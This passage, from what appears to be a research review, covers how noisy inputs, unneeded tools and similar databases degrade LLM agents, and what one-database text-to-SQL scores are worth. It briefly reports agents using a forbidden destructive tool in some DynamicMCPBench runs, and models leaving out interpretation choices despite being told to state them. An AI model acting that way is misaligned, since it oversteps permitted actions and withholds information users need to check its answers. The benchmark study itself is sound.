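*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the user's messages or the tools' outputs in existing agent tasks, with the constraint that each task stay solvable. User noise includes contradictory instructions and irrelevant details. Tool noise includes failed calls, missing data, false statements and long, useless output. A language model generated the noise, and the researchers tuned its instructions to lower the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible. They used the same instructions for all 24 model configurations they tested.

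Adding noise reduced scores by an average of 20.8% in relative terms. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 72% with user noise and to 61% with tool noise. Tool noise reduced scores more than user noise did across model families, which makes sense because a model can often infer what a badly worded request means but not the contents of a record that a tool failed to return.

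The overall figure is weak evidence about irrelevant databases, because failed calls did the most damage and a failed call isn't a distractor. Redundant tool output, which most resembles an unneeded database, did relatively little harm. The noise was also tuned against o3, which makes it more disruptive than what an agent would meet by accident.

The timing result may be more useful. For most models tested, noise in the middle of a task did more damage than noise at the start or end. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that agents are still cautious at the start and have few choices left at the end. If the same holds for SQL, an irrelevant schema might do more harm if it appears after the agent has settled on a plan than if it appears in the first file listing. No experiment described so far has tested this.

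### Adding tools the agent does not need

The nearest equivalent to a distractor database is a tool the agent could call but doesn't need. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside services. An MCP server offers a set of related tools, so adding an irrelevant server is much like adding an irrelevant database.

*MCP-Universe* (2025) compares agents given only the relevant servers with agents given seven servers and 94 tools. With the larger set, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on navigation tasks fell from 22.2% to 11.1%, and GPT-4.1's on browser tasks fell from 23.1% to 15.4%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 45 navigation tasks and 39 browser tasks, so the drops amount to about five and three tasks. These results are also the examples the paper highlights, and both models are old.

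More recent models may cope better with distractors. In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro had access to logs, a team chat and a project planner while diagnosing problems in computer systems. Removing the chat and the planner made no significant difference to accuracy, but removing the logs as well lowered it noticeably. However, with only 25 tasks, each run twice, the comparison could easily miss a drop of several points.

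Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, ran the most informative comparison of random and similar tools. Before the test, they recorded a prediction that similar tools would increase the error of calling the right tool on the wrong server by at least 15 percentage points. Each condition had 350 tasks, and a task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all three attempts.

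| Model | Solved with random tools added | Solved with similar tools added | Increase in wrong-server errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 56% | 0.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55% | 58% | 0.6 points |

The prediction failed clearly. Similar tools did not consistently lower success, and wrong-server errors remained very rare.

*Mem2ActBench* (2026) has a very different result. The model selected the right tool for 94.5% of requests when it was the only candidate, 93.5% when four random tools were added, and 69.75% when the four added tools were similar. Even after the model had selected the right tool, similar tools lowered its score for filling in the details of the call from 29.9 to 22.6. So similar tools caused errors at both steps, as similar databases seem to in text-to-SQL.

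Part of the difference may come from what happens after a wrong call. *DynamicMCPBench* plays back recorded tool results, returns an error for any call that is not in the recording, and doesn't penalize extra calls. An agent that tried a similar but wrong tool would therefore usually see an error and could try again. *Mem2ActBench* scores the tool the model selects, so a wrong selection is immediately marked wrong. The models also differ, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

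Kamiński and colleagues also measured how a larger tool catalogue affects performance. On 150 tasks, MiniMax-M3 solved 44% when it saw about eight tools, including all the ones it needed, and 36% when it saw all 1,168 tools in the catalogue. When an embedding search chose eight tools for it, it solved only 24%, because the search found all the needed tools for just 48% of tasks. Each of these percentages has a margin of error of about eight points, so the drop from 44% to 36% is uncertain. But the search clearly did more harm than the irrelevant tools it removed, much like the schema pruning methods that discarded needed columns.

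Two further experiments show that the effect of distractors depends heavily on the model and the task. *ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave models mathematical tools along with distractor tools from the same branch of mathematics. GPT-5 scored 99.2% with and without five distractors, but it called a tool on only about one problem in twenty. A model that can solve problems without tools has few chances to pick the wrong one. An agent can't answer a question about last month's sales without querying the database, so such scores don't carry over to private databases.

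*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) found that adding one unnecessary tool cut the share of questions that six models answered at all from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. So a tool can do harm even when the model doesn't call it, apparently because its presence changes which requests the model treats as part of its task. Adding a sentence about the scope of the task recovered up to 45.6 percentage points, but made models use the tool less when they needed it.

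### Why a wrong database is harder to notice

A tool for booking flights and a tool for checking the weather usually have different names and need different inputs, so a call meant for one fails on the other. SQL removes much of this protection because its syntax is the same on every database that uses the same dialect, and companies give tables like `customers` and `orders` similar columns. A query on the wrong database therefore often returns a believable value instead of an error, as with `college_library`.

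Agents that use other tools can make the same kind of mistake. An agent with access to two customer-record systems could look up the right name in the wrong one and get a believable but incorrect address. Tools that change things carry a different risk, since a mistaken deletion does damage even if someone notices it. In *DynamicMCPBench*, agents used a forbidden, destructive tool in only 75 of the 8,496 runs in which one was available. Most SQL questions only require reading data, which is safer, but errors are harder to notice because they leave no visible damage.

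The user may then be the last safeguard, and can only help if the agent reveals which choices it made. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested how often models reveal their choices about a calculation. Suppose one film costs $6 to rent for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Two queries for the average rental price per day could both run and return plausible results, with one averaging the films' daily prices to get $2.00 and the other dividing the average price by the average number of days to get $1.50.

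They wrote 204 sets of three requests. In each set, one request specifies the first calculation, one specifies the second, and one leaves the choice open. They prompted the models to state any important assumption and to give SQL for other reasonable interpretations. Two of the models were from OpenAI (GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5).

Even with these instructions, the models mentioned the open choice in only 38% to 70% of the sets. When a model could do both calculations correctly, it returned both for the open request only 15% to 58% of the time. The missing calculation was rarely too hard, since the models got it right 72% to 94% of the time when asked for it alone.

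The discrepancy can be large. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference query counts transactions and returns 2,260, but counting each account once gives 55. Either number could seem plausible to someone who doesn't know the data.

Xu and colleagues gave the models one database each, so they didn't test whether models disclose a choice between databases. Such disclosure could be even rarer, because an agent that stopped at the first plausible database may not have identified any alternatives. But a database's name is much easier to report than an assumption in a formula. The software around the agent can copy the name from the query log and print it beside every answer. This helps only if the user knows which database is right, and they may not recognize a name like `crm_prod_2_old`.

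Their remedy for calculation choices is to use one model call to check whether a request is open, then answer each interpretation in a separate call. Compared with giving a single answer, this added 29 to 63 percentage points to the share of open requests that had every interpretation answered. An agent could similarly check whether any other database in the catalogue fits the question before it submits its result. This would require extra calls and would work only if the search finds the other database, but it seems well worth testing. If another database does fit, the agent would also have a reason to ask the user which one they mean.

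### A weakness of agents, or of the systems around them?

One reading is that language models tend to treat everything in their context as relevant. This fits the drops in performance across seven models in *Lost in the Noise* and nearly all of the models in *AgentNoiseBench*. Stronger models were not much better protected. Hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 38%, compared with 30% for gpt-oss-120b, which started from a lower score. *AgentNoiseBench* likewise found no close link between reasoning ability and robustness. In the runs examined, reasoning models often mistook noise for an important clue and built an elaborate argument around it. If this reading is right, newer models could still be vulnerable even though they write better SQL.

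The other reading is that much of the harm comes from particular interfaces, retrievers and older models. The same kind of distractor can do great harm or none, depending on whether a wrong call returns an error, how the retriever ranks passages, or whether the prompt includes one extra sentence. Training can also help. In *Lost in the Noise*, training that rewarded models for picking out the useful information raised the average score with hard negatives present from 24.6 to 33.4 for Qwen3-4B and from 41.6 to 44.4 for Qwen3-30B. Most of the models in these tests are also well behind the best ones available in December 2026.

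The readings are compatible, but they lead to different predictions for database agents. Unrelated databases should become less of a problem as models improve and interfaces give clearer feedback. Similar databases probably will too, if the schema or the stored data shows which one is right. But a better model won't help with near-copies when neither the question nor the stored data distinguishes them.

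The results on silent choices are harder to attribute to old models, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models are recent. These models could compute the other answer but often didn't mention it, so better SQL alone would not fix the problem.

### What a one-database score is worth

A high score in a one-database test is good evidence that the agent can write correct SQL once it has the right database, at least for similar schemas and questions. That is most of what a buyer needs to know if users choose the database from a menu, or if the software gives each team access to only one. As with other tests, faulty reference answers and public data that the model may have seen in training can still make the score unreliable.

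When an agent has to choose the database, its score on a one-database test is closer to an upper limit on its accuracy. The score also may not show which of two agents is better. Suppose one agent scores 90% on that test but finds the right database only 80% of the time. It will answer about 72% of questions correctly. Another agent that scores 80% on the test but finds the right database 95% of the time will answer about 76% correctly.

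The score also doesn't show what kinds of errors an agent makes. An agent that fails with an error message wastes the user's time, while one that returns last year's sales from an archived copy may lead the user to a bad decision. Before relying on an agent, a company should run a sample of its own questions against its full catalogue, including the old copies, and check which database each answer came from. If many answers come from the wrong copies, removing the agent's access to them is likely to be a cheaper fix than using a better model.
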